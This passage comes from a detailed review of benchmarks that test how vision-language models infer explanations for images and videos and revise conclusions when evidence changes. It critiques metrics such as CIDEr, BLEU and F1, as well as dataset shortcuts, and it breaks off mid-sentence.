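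Ventura and colleagues also had the models explain their choices. Crowd workers accepted at most half of the explanations a model gave for its correct choices, compared with 95% of people's explanations, even though an explanation needed only one worker's approval to pass. This illustrates a warning by Salimi and colleagues that higher accuracy on abductive tests does not necessarily mean that a model is inferring explanations.

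### Choosing missing steps and written causes

*VideoABC* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can infer a series of events. Given the starting state and goal of an instructional video, the model chooses the most plausible sequence of steps between them. The dataset has 13,526 questions from 11,827 videos, and an algorithm selected wrong options that were hard to tell from the right one. In a second task, the model must answer why the rejected options are less plausible, which should expose a model that chooses by appearance alone. As in NL-Eye, the best model was much better at choosing an answer than at giving reasons. This model, a network that the researchers designed for the dataset, scored about 74% on the first task and 45% on the second, while people scored over 90% on both.

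All of these scores come from models that are now old. In *MMR-Life*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 2,646 questions about sets of real-life images. In the 307 abductive questions, the model chooses the most plausible of five explanations for an event.

| | Abductive questions | Deductive questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.8% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 79.4% |
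| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

GPT-5 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on deduction but only 7 points higher on abduction. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only two more abductive questions correctly than GPT-5. Newer models have replaced all three, so the table is more useful for seeing how unevenly the abilities improved than for judging how good models are today.

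Two features of the benchmark affect the size of the gap. Li and colleagues took the wrong text options from mistakes by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and an open model, so the OpenAI models had to reject errors that they or a closely related model had made. The human scores come from 12 students who gave 600 answers to a sample of 210 questions, fewer than 90 for each of the seven kinds of reasoning. A 25-point gap is too large to be due to chance in that sample, but its exact size is uncertain.

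Li and colleagues also classified 140 errors by each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drawn equally from all seven kinds of reasoning. They attributed 32% to faulty reasoning, such as confusing cause with effect, and only 12% to perception. This is hard to reconcile with Ventura and colleagues' conclusion that perception is the main problem. The newer models and different questions may explain the disagreement, but researchers also can't always tell from a wrong answer whether the model misread the picture or misjudged what it meant.

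### Writing the missing event

*Visual Abductive Reasoning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can infer a hidden event in a video from the other events. The dataset has 8,606 items made from 3,718 YouTube, television and film videos, which contain about four events each on average. In each item, the researchers black out one event that can be inferred from the others, and the model writes a sentence about every event, including the hidden one. In one video, a man falls off a running horse, and some time later other people take him to hospital. One item hides the event in between, when he presumably lay on the ground, hurt. The hidden event can also come first or last, and another item from the same video hides the trip to hospital, so the model has to predict it. The Detective task in *Black Swan* also hides part of a video, but its videos show unexpected events.

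Liang and colleagues use five automatic measures to score each sentence by its similarity to a single reference sentence. One of them, CIDEr, counts shared runs of words, gives more weight to runs that are rare in the dataset, and can exceed 100. On CIDEr, ten volunteers who wrote explanations for 500 items scored 147.79. REASONER, the network the researchers built for the task, scored 30.75, and the best of five existing video-captioning models scored 25.14.

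People scored almost five times as high as REASONER on the hidden events, but most of that gap must come from something other than abduction, such as recognising what happens in a clip or wording a sentence in the style of the dataset. The gap was also about 117 points for the visible events, which require no abduction. People scored 155.72 on those and REASONER scored 38.27. REASONER did lose proportionally more when the event was hidden, about 20% of its score compared with 5% for people. The small drop for people suggests that most of the hidden events were easy to guess.

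CIDEr also exaggerates the difference in quality. REASONER's CIDEr score for describing visible events was a quarter of the human score. In a separate study, three volunteers compared its descriptions of such events with descriptions by people, and judged REASONER's to be as good or better about half the time. They preferred REASONER's description in 16.0% of cases and the person's in 39.5%, and found the two equally good in 35.3%.

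### How a good explanation can score zero

*AbductiveMLLM* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which scores don't match the quality of the explanations. A man throws a frisbee and his dog brings it back. The next event is hidden, and in the last event the man wipes the frisbee. The reference sentence for the hidden event is "The man throws it again and the dog returns it."

BLEU@4, another of the five measures, is simple enough to work out by hand. Let p₁ be the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the same share for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. Leaving out a penalty for short answers,

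BLEU@4 = 100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The first two answers below come from models that Chang and colleagues tested. The other two are invented for comparison.

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man throws the frisbee again and the dog catches it. | 8/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 1/8 | 35 |
| The dog runs after the frisbee and brings it back to the trainer. | 5/13 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
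| The man throws it again and the dog ignores it. | 9/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 78 |
| His pet drops the disc in a muddy puddle. | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second answer describes almost the same event as the reference and scores zero. The third gets the outcome wrong and scores highest. The fourth also scores zero, although its muddy puddle is a better explanation than the reference for why the man wipes the frisbee. In practice, researchers pool the counts over the whole test, so one zero doesn't cancel what the other answers contribute to the score, but an answer like the fourth adds almost nothing.

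BERTScore compares words by how a language model represents them in context, so it can give "brings it back" credit for matching "returns it". It would still penalise the puddle, which is a different event. *GEAR* found the same fault in scoring hypotheses about rules. *Finding the Trigger* (2025) makes the related objection that the explanations in Liang and colleagues' dataset depend on their writers' subjective judgment, and bases its own task on causal relations between events in the video. Hessel and colleagues avoid the problem by having people rate many candidates, but this limits their test to selection.

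### AbductiveMLLM: proposals from text and guidance from an image generator

Chang and colleagues tried to improve how a model writes the missing event. Their system, AbductiveMLLM, is built around Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, and works as follows when the missing event is in the middle:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption for each visible clip.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the captions, but not the video, and proposes what happened in the gap. It does this many times, with a setting that makes its answers more varied.
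3. A filter scores each proposal. It represents the clips before the gap, the proposal and the clips after the gap as lists of numbers, or vectors, and calculates

   score = cos(v_before + v_proposal, v_after).

A proposal scores high if adding it to the earlier events points towards the later ones. Qwen2-VL-7B then receives the three best proposals and the video, with random pixels in place of the missing event, and writes the explanation.

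The image generator comes in during training. Stable Diffusion, the generator that Chang and colleagues adapted, makes pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Its denoising loss measures how badly it predicts the noise in a picture. The researchers feed it frames from the visible clips together with Qwen's internal representation of its answer. The more that representation reveals about the scene, the easier the noise is to predict. Training minimises this loss along with the usual error in the wording:

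total loss = wording loss + 5 × denoising loss.

This pushes Qwen towards representations from which a picture could be made. The quality of the picture itself doesn't matter.

The filter is trained on questionable examples. For each reference explanation, GPT-4o-mini writes 100 alternatives that differ in meaning but still fit the captions, and the filter is trained to score them lower than the reference. Some of these alternatives may be as good as the reference, as the muddy puddle is, so the single-reference problem affects training as well as scoring.

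The table gives scores for the hidden events in Liang and colleagues' test.

| System | BLEU@4 | CIDEr | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.35 | 147.79 | 40.59 |
| AbductiveMLLM | 6.54 | 57.04 | 36.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the dataset | 5.67 | 50.82 | 36.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not trained on it | 2.41 | 29.25 | 30.01 |
| REASONER | 3.44 | 30.75 | 30.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not trained on it | 0.63 | 7.30 | 12.27 |
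| VTrans, a captioning model from 2018 | 0.71 | 7.11 | 22.13 |

The fairest comparison for AbductiveMLLM is with the same Qwen model trained on the same data for the same number of rounds. AbductiveMLLM scores 6.22 points higher on CIDEr, which closes about 6% of the gap to the human score. On a second dataset, of cooking videos, the gain was 9.26 points. Ordinary training on the dataset raised Qwen's CIDEr score by much more, over 21 points.

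It is unclear how much of that larger gain reflects better explanations, and the last two rows give a reason for doubt. VTrans processes each event separately, and the hidden event is a blank clip, so it had essentially no evidence about what to write. GPT-4o-mini could reason from the visible events, and its explanations were probably better, but it got almost the same CIDEr score and a far lower BERTScore. For the frisbee video, it wrote a long, general sentence about a dog and its owner training or playing, which is broadly true but looks nothing like the short references. A model trained on the dataset learns the references' style, so its score can rise even if its inferences don't improve.

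Style matters less in comparing AbductiveMLLM with the trained Qwen model, because both learned from the same sentences. The evidence is stronger for the image generator than for the proposals. The generator alone raised CIDEr from 50.82 to 55.00, and adding three proposals raised it to 57.04. But with one, six or ten proposals, the score was lower than with none. Chang and colleagues made these comparisons on the test set, so the advantage of three proposals may be partly luck.

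### How far ordinary expectations go

These datasets favour the expected explanation, sometimes by design. Hessel and colleagues encouraged workers to think beyond the literal scene but stay within real-world expectations. Liang and colleagues let annotators vote to delete an item if they couldn't infer a plausible explanation from the visible events, which tends to remove items with surprising explanations. In NL-Eye, the designers' reasons often follow the pattern "Usually, X tends to Y". One premise image shows a wallet with a family photograph, and the correct hypothesis shows a man's hand with a wedding ring. Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the man might be married and not wear a ring, or that the scenes might tell a story of loss.

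Such items still require a model to find out what the scene contains. When Hessel and colleagues hid the contents of the marked region from one of their CLIP models, it ranked the right inference first 18.9% of the time, down from 30.5%. When it was given only the region's position and size, with no picture, it did so 1.3% of the time. A high retrieval score therefore can't come from a prior alone, because picking the right inference out of 1,000 requires some information about the picture.

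Once a scene has been described in words, however, general knowledge supplies much of the answer. In Sherlock's comparison task, a language model given a worker's description of the clue but no image scored 19.3, while the best model with the image scored 27.1. In NL-Eye, two older text models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 65% and 68% on the written descriptions, higher than any model scored on the pictures. REASONER kept about half of its CIDEr score for hidden events when it received only written descriptions of the visible ones.

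A high score on these tests is thus good evidence that a model can recognise an everyday scene and connect it with its usual causes and consequences. That would be enough for a household robot to warn someone about a wet floor. The score is weak evidence that the model would give up the usual explanation if a detail in the picture ruled it out, because the items rarely contain such a detail. AbductiveMLLM also relies on scenes having their usual explanations. Its proposals come from GPT-4o-mini, which receives only captions of the scene and is instructed to find the most plausible event. If the rider had landed on his feet and gone to hospital to visit a friend, GPT-4o-mini would probably have proposed only injuries, and the filter could only have picked the best three of them.

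## Tests of revising a conclusion when evidence is added or changed

In a test of revision, a model might be told that the rider who fell off his horse landed on his feet, and asked how this affects the guess that he was hurt. Some researchers have built such tests by adding a sentence to a photograph or video clip. Others have used a picture that shows an exception to a rule, or changed the picture after the model has answered.

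These tests measure two abilities, labelling and withdrawal. In labelling, the model says whether an update strengthens or weakens someone else's hypothesis. In withdrawal, the model must drop its own earlier answer when the evidence no longer supports it. A model can be good at labelling and bad at withdrawal.

### Adding a sentence to a photograph

*Defeasible Visual Entailment* (Zhang, Jing and Gogate, 2025) adapts the text task of Rudinger and colleagues to photographs. Part of the text dataset consists of 10,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, taken from the older SNLI collection, in which the premise neither proves nor rules out the hypothesis. SNLI's premises are captions of Flickr30k photographs, so the researchers replaced each caption with its photograph and kept the existing hypotheses and updates. For example, one photograph shows a brown dog running through a grassy field, and the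 hypothesis is that a dog is chasing a rabbit. The update "The dog is a hunting dog" strengthens the hypothesis, and an update about a bouncing ball weakens it. The test set has 203 photographs and 1,972 updates, half of which strengthen a hypothesis and half of which weaken one.

This method is inexpensive, but the crowd workers wrote their updates for the captions, and a photograph shows much more than its caption mentions. A sentence about the ball in the grass adds nothing if the ball is already visible, and the hypothesis is already settled if a rabbit is visible. Zhang and colleagues do not report having people check the updates against the photographs.

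In the labelling task, GPT-4o scored 81.8% without any training on the dataset. Three older networks trained on it scored between 68.1% and 71.1%, with CLIP the highest. The open model LLaVA-1.5, also untrained on the dataset, scored 52.1%, about the same as guessing. Two other open models, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, scored 31%, although giving the same label every time would score 50%. They probably often wrote something that was neither label.

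The researchers report no human score for this task and no score for a model that reads only the text. The missing text-only score matters more, because a model could infer without the photograph that a hunting dog is more likely to chase a rabbit.

### A learned score for written updates

In the writing task, a model receives the photograph, the hypothesis and an instruction to strengthen or weaken it. To grade the results, Zhang and colleagues trained an evaluator that gives each update a number, s, which should be high for strengtheners and low for weakeners. An image-recognition network turns the photograph into a vector i, BERT turns the hypothesis and update together into a vector e, and the score is a weighted sum of the two:

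s = w₁·i + w₂·e + b.

The training data gave the direction of each update but not its strength. The researchers therefore treated the photograph's caption as a neutral update and trained the evaluator to score strengtheners above it and weakeners below it. For one update, this pairwise loss is

loss = −log σ(l × (s_update − s_caption)),

where l is +1 for a strengthener and −1 for a weakener, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If an update scores two points above the caption, the loss is 0.13 when it is a strengthener and 2.13 when it is a weakener, so training pushes the weakener's score down. In the total loss, the pairwise part has a weight of 0.1 and an ordinary labelling loss has a weight of 0.9.

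Three people rated 812 updates by GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". The evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their ratings for GPT-4o's updates and 0.77 for LLaVA's. BERTScore's correlations were slightly negative, but the comparison is unfair because BERTScore measures similarity to a reference sentence, so a good weakener should get a high BERTScore and a low rating. The evaluator's correlations are also weak evidence that it can grade strength. People gave GPT-4o's strengtheners an average of 4.6 and its weakeners 1.5, so a program that recognised only the direction would also correlate strongly with the ratings.

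The formula for s has another consequence. An update and the caption it is compared with belong to the same photograph, so the term w₁·i is the same in both scores and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

s_update − s_caption = w₂·(e_update − e_caption).

The evaluator therefore can't learn anything about the image from the pairwise loss. It can from the labelling loss, but the photograph can only raise or lower the scores of all its updates by the same amount, so it never changes which of two updates scores higher. An evaluator that hardly uses the photograph still agrees closely with people, which suggests that the words of the hypothesis and update are usually enough to judge the update. This evidence is indirect, but it supports the same conclusion as the hunting dog example.

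In the writing task, five of the six models, when asked for evidence against a hypothesis, wrote sentences that on average left it about as likely as before or made it slightly more likely. People rated the models' updates on a scale where 3 is neutral and higher ratings mean the hypothesis became more likely. Updates meant to weaken a hypothesis averaged 1.5 for GPT-4o but between 3.1 and 3.8 for the other five models. Updates meant to strengthen one averaged between 3.1 and 4.6 across the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of the models fell back on describing the picture.

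The researchers also used the evaluator to improve GPT-4o's updates. They returned each poor update to the model with its score and asked for a better version, up to three times. The average score of its strengtheners rose from 3.64 to 4.07, but people's average rating rose only from 4.60 to 4.67. For weakeners, the average score fell from −2.52 to −2.92 and the average rating from 1.47 to 1.43. Most of the improvement appeared in the evaluator's scores and not in people's ratings, although the ratings were already so close to the ends of the scale that they had little room to move.

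### Adding a sentence to a clip

*Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* applies the same two tasks to video. Its 986 items come from VIOLIN, a dataset that pairs clips from television series and films with true and false statements about them. Most of the clips clearly confirm or refute the statement, which leaves nothing to revise, so the researchers cut out the segment that does so and used the rest, about 16 seconds on average, as the premise. An annotator then wrote an update based on the missing segment, and two others checked and corrected it.

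In one clip, a man recently home from hospital sits on a couch while a woman urges him to go out. The hypothesis is that she tries to lift him off the couch and he resists. The update is that he obeyed her and got up. VideoLLaMA2, an open video model, labelled the update a strengthener, with the explanation that his obedience suggested he had been reluctant before.

The mistake was typical of that model. The version of VideoLLaMA2 that also receives the soundtrack answered "strengthener" for 95.23% of the items. Its accuracy was 52.94%, which looks like guessing, but the errors were far from random. The test contains 493 strengtheners and 493 weakeners, and the numbers work out as follows:

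- The model labelled 98.17% of the strengtheners correctly, or 484.
- It answered "strengthener" 939 times in all, so 455 of those answers were for weakeners.
- That leaves 38 weakeners that it labelled correctly, or about 8%.

A system with this bias would treat nearly every new fact as support for what it already believed. Accuracy can't reveal this, because with equal numbers of both labels it is the average of the two rates, and 98% and 8% have the same average as 53% and 53%. F1, another common measure, can be even more misleading. It combines the share of strengtheners that the model finds with the share of its "strengthener" answers that are right, and gives no credit for recognising a weakener. A program that always answers "strengthener" gets an F1 of 66.7 on this test.

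The table gives both rates for all six models. The rate for weakeners follows from the published accuracy and the rate for strengtheners.

| Model | Strengtheners labelled correctly | Weakeners labelled correctly | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2, with sound | 98% | 8% | 52.9% | 67.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2, without sound | 78% | 42% | 59.8% | 66.0 |
| VideoLLaMA, with sound | 48% | 62% | 55.1% | 51.7 |
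| VideoLLaMA, without sound | 35% | 71% | 52.7% | 42.5 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 33% | 89% | 61.1% | 45.6 |
| VideoGPT+ | 63% | 82% | 72.8% | 70.0 |

Video-ChatGPT was biased the other way and missed two thirds of the strengtheners. Its accuracy was eight points higher than that of VideoLLaMA2 with sound, but its F1 was 22 points lower, only because F1 doesn't count the label the model favoured. The researchers conclude from F1 that sound helps the models. For VideoLLaMA2, the other columns suggest the opposite, since adding sound lowered accuracy by seven points and made the model's answers far more one-sided.

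Reporting the two rates separately takes no extra work and would expose this kind of failure in any test with two answers. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are more useful for deciding how to score such tests than for judging how current models behave.

### Making a model argue both sides

To reduce the bias, the researchers had each model argue for both labels before anything was decided. Their method has these steps:

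1. The video model writes one rationale for why the update strengthens the hypothesis and one for why it weakens it.
2. The video model describes the clip, a speech recogniser transcribes the dialogue, and a language model merges the two into a single description.
3. A language model reads the hypothesis, the update, the description and both rationales, corrects errors in the reasoning, and chooses a label.

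With this method, the accuracy of the version of VideoLLaMA2 with sound rose from 52.9% to 78.8%. The model labelled about 72% of the strengtheners and 85% of the weakeners correctly. In the couch example, the language model's output stated that a man who obeys is no longer resisting.

The gains were large for five of the six models and smaller for VideoGPT+, which rose from 72.8% to 77.2%. The models' accuracies had spread over 20 points, but afterwards all six lay between 76.6% and 78.8%. The language model that makes the final choice is probably responsible for most of this, so the gains don't show that the video models became better at revising a conclusion.

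The researchers also removed parts of the method for four of the models. Without the rationales for both sides, accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. For VideoLLaMA2 with sound, this also reversed the bias, and the system labelled 97% of the weakeners but only 45% of the strengtheners correctly. Without the description of the clip, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3 points. The language model needed very little information about the clip beyond the rationales, which come from a model that watched it.

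In the writing task, the researchers again had a language model improve the video model's updates. GPT-4o graded 36% of VideoGPT+'s original updates and 53% of the revised ones as good. People who graded a sample of 100 saw a much larger gain, from 21% to 88%. GPT-4o, which read a description of the clip instead of watching it, also judged that 29% of the revised updates were meant to weaken the hypothesis but strengthened it. People found no such errors in their sample. The benchmark is supposed to detect confusion between strengthening and weakening, and GPT-4o may well have made that mistake itself when grading.

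### What the text alone gives away

The researchers wrote strengtheners for VIOLIN's true statements and weakeners for its false ones, so anyone who can tell whether a statement is true can label the update without reading it. The statements themselves may contain clues, because people inventing false statements may favour certain words or less likely events. A model that recognises a scene from a popular series may also know how it ended. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such clues in text datasets, where the hypothesis alone partly predicted whether a premise supported it.

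A model that can tell true statements from false ones 65% of the time by their wording will score 65% on the clips without reading the update. This skill does not help on the photographs, because each hypothesis comes with several strengtheners and several weakeners. Researchers could fix the video test by writing an update of each type for every statement, although the update that goes against the facts would no longer come from the missing segment.

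Balanced hypotheses don't remove every shortcut, because the hypothesis and update together may still reveal the label. For example, a model can tell that "he obeyed" counts against "he resists" without seeing the couch. The video test may be easier in this respect. Its updates replace the segment that settled the question, so some of them nearly prove or disprove the hypothesis. A model then only has to notice whether two sentences agree, whereas the hunting dog example requires knowledge about dogs.

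Neither benchmark includes scores for a model given only the hypothesis, or the hypothesis and update without the photograph or clip, though these would be easy to obtain. Without them, an accuracy of 82% on the photographs or 79% on the clips shows that a system can often tell how an added sentence affects a claim, but not that it relates the sentence to the visual input.

Both benchmarks measure labelling, not whether a model revises its own conclusions. The model receives the premise, hypothesis and update together, so it has not already concluded that the dog is chasing a rabbit. The yes/no questions in *Black Swan* also supply the hypothesis.

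### When the picture defeats a general rule

*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents the new evidence in an image, whereas the tests above present it in text. Reading a book is normally good, but a photograph showing that the reader is at the wheel of a car defeats that judgment. The general norm works like one of Reiter's default rules, and the model has to recognize from the image that the rule doesn't apply.

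NormLens, a benchmark by Han and colleagues, contains about 10,000 human judgments of some 2,000 situations, with a written explanation for each judgment. Han and colleagues compared models with the average human judgment and concluded that the task is hard for models but generally easy for people. Models agreed more with people after training on social knowledge taken from large language models.

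This design avoids the main weakness of the added sentence. The words "reading a book" don't show that the reader is driving, so a model that ignores the picture can only repeat the usual verdict. However, the test needs some images that make an action wrong and others that make it acceptable. If every image made the action wrong, a model could score well by condemning everything, which would be one-sided answering again. The design also doesn't test whether a model withdraws a verdict, because the model sees the exception before giving one.

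### Changing the image under the model's own reasoning

Testing whether a model will withdraw a conclusion requires the model to have reached one first. For *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of similar images from four benchmarks of mathematics and exam questions, using an image generator to change a detail that alters the answer. After a model had finished reasoning about one image, they secretly swapped in the other. They left the reasoning in place, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

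Most of the models answered as if the image had not changed. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open model, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when given only the new image, but 34.1% after a swap. The models did about equally well on both images of a pair when given each one separately, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy fell most for thinking models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It fell 48.3 points for the thinking version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 17.9 points for the ordinary version.

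In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same image pairs to test what the models relied on. For each of 16 open models, they kept only the pairs in which the model answered correctly for each image alone, so any failure after the swap came from the earlier reasoning or how the researchers presented it. They measured how often a model gave the new image's answer (the visual update rate) and how often it repeated the old one (the prior-answer rate). In one analysis that pooled all 16 models, 59% of responses matched the new image and 34% the old one.

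The old reasoning contains observations, deductions and a final answer, and the researchers deleted these parts separately. Suppose the question asks for the perimeter of a triangle and the model wrote that the sides are 3, 4 and 5, which makes 12. The lengths and their sum are evidence, and the statement that the answer is 12 is the final answer. To measure the effect of each deletion, Fan and colleagues compared how probable the model found the two answers:

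m = (average log-probability per token of the new answer) − (the same for the old answer).

A positive m means the model favors the new image's answer. Deleting the evidence raised m by 2.07 on average. For a one-token answer (a word or word fragment), an increase of this size makes the new answer about eight times as likely relative to the old one. Deleting the final answer raised m by 0.07, and deleting the same length of other text as the evidence raised it by 0.06.

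When the models wrote freely, deleting the evidence led them to give the new answer 44 points more often, and the old one 63 points less often, than deleting other text of the same length. Models that fail to update are therefore mostly reusing old observations as if these described the current picture, rather than repeating a conclusion they had already stated.

Reversing the order of the evidence sentences also helped, but much less, raising the share of new answers by about 6 points. A well-ordered argument seems somewhat easier to reuse than a jumbled one.

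### Whether a corrected answer stays corrected

A model that gives the new answer may still be relying on the old evidence. To test this, Fan and colleagues took cases in which a model had reached the new answer, then deleted the sentences where it described what the new image showed. The model still had access to the new image, but it gave the old answer in 69.0% of cases, compared with 9.8% when the sentences were kept.

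Deleting part of an argument could confuse any model, so the researchers did the same to models that had never seen the old image. Their rate of old answers rose only from 1.3% to 7.2%. Subtracting this rise leaves an effect of about 53 points from the old reasoning:

(69.0 − 9.8) − (7.2 − 1.3) ≈ 53.

The corrected answers were fairly stable when the researchers left the model's sentences in place, as they would be in ordinary use. When the researchers asked the same question again, recovered models gave the old answer only one point more often than models without the old reasoning. But long conversations can lose earlier text, and a correction that depends on a few sentences is more fragile than one the model can rebuild from the picture.

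When the next question required a new calculation with the same quantity, such as doubling the perimeter, models that had not recovered from the error gave the answer that followed from the old image 45 points more often than models without the old reasoning.

### Blocking the old reasoning

Fan and colleagues also tried to prevent the reuse. A language model draws on earlier words and image patches through attention, which gives each of them a weight. The researchers left the old reasoning in the conversation and repeated the question in a new user message, but set the old reasoning's weight to zero both while the model read that message and while it wrote its answer.

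Across five Qwen models, the share of answers matching the old image fell from 39.2% to 3.7%, and the share matching the new image rose from 35.3% to 53.6%. The share matching neither image rose from about 25% to about 43%, even though these models could answer for both images when they saw them separately. The 256-token limit and the instruction to answer concisely may partly explain this. Those constraints would hurt thinking models most, and the 8-billion-parameter thinking model gave the new answer only 35.8% of the time.

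The two studies had different results on whether a simple request is enough. Shi and colleagues found that a user's instruction to look at the image again almost eliminated the problem in the two sizes of Qwen3-VL they tried, and brought the largest model back from 34.1% to 85.4%. Fan and colleagues found no reliable gain from asking again without blocking the old reasoning. They used a smaller, older model and different wording, and asked for short answers, any of which may explain the difference.

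A critic could object that the swap is unfair, because images don't normally change during reasoning and it is sensible for a model to rely on its earlier reasoning. Fan and colleagues partly answer this with errors that arose without a swap. They gave four Qwen3-VL models a second try at questions the models had got wrong, using the same images. The models corrected between 21% and 42% of their errors when the faulty reasoning was still in context, compared with between 46% and 61% when it was removed.

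Both studies used only open models, and Shi and colleagues explain that closed models don't allow this kind of intervention. Results varied widely among the open models. When Fan and colleagues presented the old reasoning as a finished reply and asked the question again, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer 22.6% of the time, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B did so 88% of the time. They ran Qwen3.5 without its thinking mode, which probably helped it.

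The questions also have little to do with everyday scenes. Each has an exact answer that follows from a figure, and no common expectation favours one answer over another. The studies therefore measure withdrawal well, but they don't test whether a model withdraws a plausible explanation such as "the driver ran a red light". The two defeasible entailment benchmarks use everyday scenes but don't require withdrawal. A test that covered both would ask a model to explain an everyday scene in its own words, then give it evidence against that explanation.

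### Changed charts without an earlier answer

Jiang and colleagues also changed the evidence behind a question. They took 440 questions about charts from three existing benchmarks, had a model rewrite each chart as code, and used the code to draw ten versions with different data. A program calculated the new answers. Each model tested received one chart and one question at a time, with no record of its answer to the original.

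When a model had answered correctly for the original chart, the researchers classed its answer for the changed chart as a correct update, a stale prediction (the original answer, now wrong) or a noisy update (a different wrong answer).

| Source of the charts | Models | Correct | Noisy | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
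| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

Noisy updates were more common than stale ones everywhere. When a model failed on a changed chart, it had usually misread the new chart or miscalculated rather than repeated the old answer. In the image swaps, by contrast, most failures repeated the old answer. This difference is what one would expect if written reasoning in the conversation is the main source of stale answers.

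The table exaggerates the harm done by changing the data. A model with a 70% chance of answering any version of a chart correctly would fail on 30% of the changed charts whose originals it had answered correctly, even though the change made nothing harder. On CharXiv, the proprietary models' overall accuracy was slightly higher on the changed charts (61.6%) than on the originals (59.2%).

ChartMuseum gives clearer evidence of a real effect. The same models scored 56.7% on its original charts and 57.1% on charts redrawn with the same data, but 44.7% when the data changed. GPT-5.4, the strongest of them on the changed charts, fell from 70.4% to 55.4%. Some of the changed charts were simply harder. In one, the month when a line peaked no longer had a label on the axis, so the model had to work it out from the neighbouring months.

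The models couldn't see their earlier answers, so a stale prediction might come from having memorised a published chart during training. One chart shows the ages at which people take up various activities, and the models were asked which time-wasting activity lasts longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Watching TV" for both the original chart and a changed version for which that answer was wrong. Its reasoning about the changed chart fitted the original better.

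Jiang and colleagues had another model score how much the reasoning about a changed chart repeated specific claims about the original. For three leading models, scores averaged 86 to 89 out of 100 for stale predictions and 58 to 66 for noisy updates. But a model that gives the same answer twice will tend to give similar reasons, whether it remembers the original chart or misreads both versions in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the cause is memory, misreading or chance.

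### Updating a search, and the cost of revising too readily

Models seem to do much better when the new evidence is a clear view of the place in question. In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided each of 150 large aerial or satellite images, all containing a small target, into nine regions. A model first gave a probability for each region. It then received a close-up of either the target or an irrelevant area and gave its probabilities again.

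After a close-up of the target, nearly all the probability moved to the correct region. After a close-up of an irrelevant area, the probability assigned to that area fell almost to zero, and the probability assigned to the correct region rose. Bayes' rule requires this pattern. Suppose a model assigns 30% to the area it is about to inspect and 20% to the region with the target. If the close-up shows that the target isn't in the inspected area, the 20% should rise to 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. The average probabilities moved in the right direction, but the study doesn't compare the size of the change with what Bayes' rule prescribes.

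The task is closer to withdrawing a conclusion than labelling is, since the model revises its own estimate. But it is an easy case, because the model had only said where the target might be and had not written an argument with many observations that the close-up then contradicted.

Every image swap that Shi's and Fan's teams used requires a new answer, so a model that abandoned its conclusion whenever someone asked would do well on these tests. In real use, it would also abandon correct conclusions. In *Beyond Local Surprise*, Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026) measured how much such behaviour hurts accuracy, using a simpler system built on CLIP. The system follows a conversation about a photograph it can't see, keeps a running estimate of what the speakers mean, and then picks the photograph from a large collection. A version that moved its estimate by a fixed 10% after each message ranked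 the right photograph first 11.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a version that made larger revisions when a message conflicted more with its estimate.

The system is not a vision-language model that answers questions, so the figures don't apply to such models, although the risk does. The photograph and video benchmarks can't detect it either, because every update in them is meant to strengthen or weaken the hypothesis. The text benchmark *DERELAB* includes facts that should not change the conclusion. A visual test could do the same by sometimes swapping in an image that differs only in a detail irrelevant to the question and checking that the model keeps its answer.

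## Tests built on unexpected events in video

Home videos of accidents and pranks are a ready source of atypical scenes. A typical video begins with something ordinary, such as a couple docking a boat, which then goes wrong in a way few viewers would predict. Researchers can also stop the video partway, record what people expect, and then show them more, so the new evidence is video instead of an added sentence. *Black Swan* introduced BlackSwanSuite, a benchmark that uses both these videos and this procedure. Models have to infer an event that the researchers cut out of a clip, or judge people's earlier guesses about it.

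### Cutting a clip into three parts

The clips come from Oops!, a 2020 collection of YouTube "fail" videos in which annotators marked the moment things go wrong. The researchers removed clips from its test set if they contained several scenes or if annotators disagreed about when things went wrong. They kept 1,655 clips, half of them shorter than nine seconds. Traffic accidents and children's mishaps each make up 24% of the clips and pool accidents 16%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used 1600 YouTube fail videos to show AI models struggle*.

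A program then cuts each clip. If the clip lasts L seconds and the marked moment is t, the parts are:

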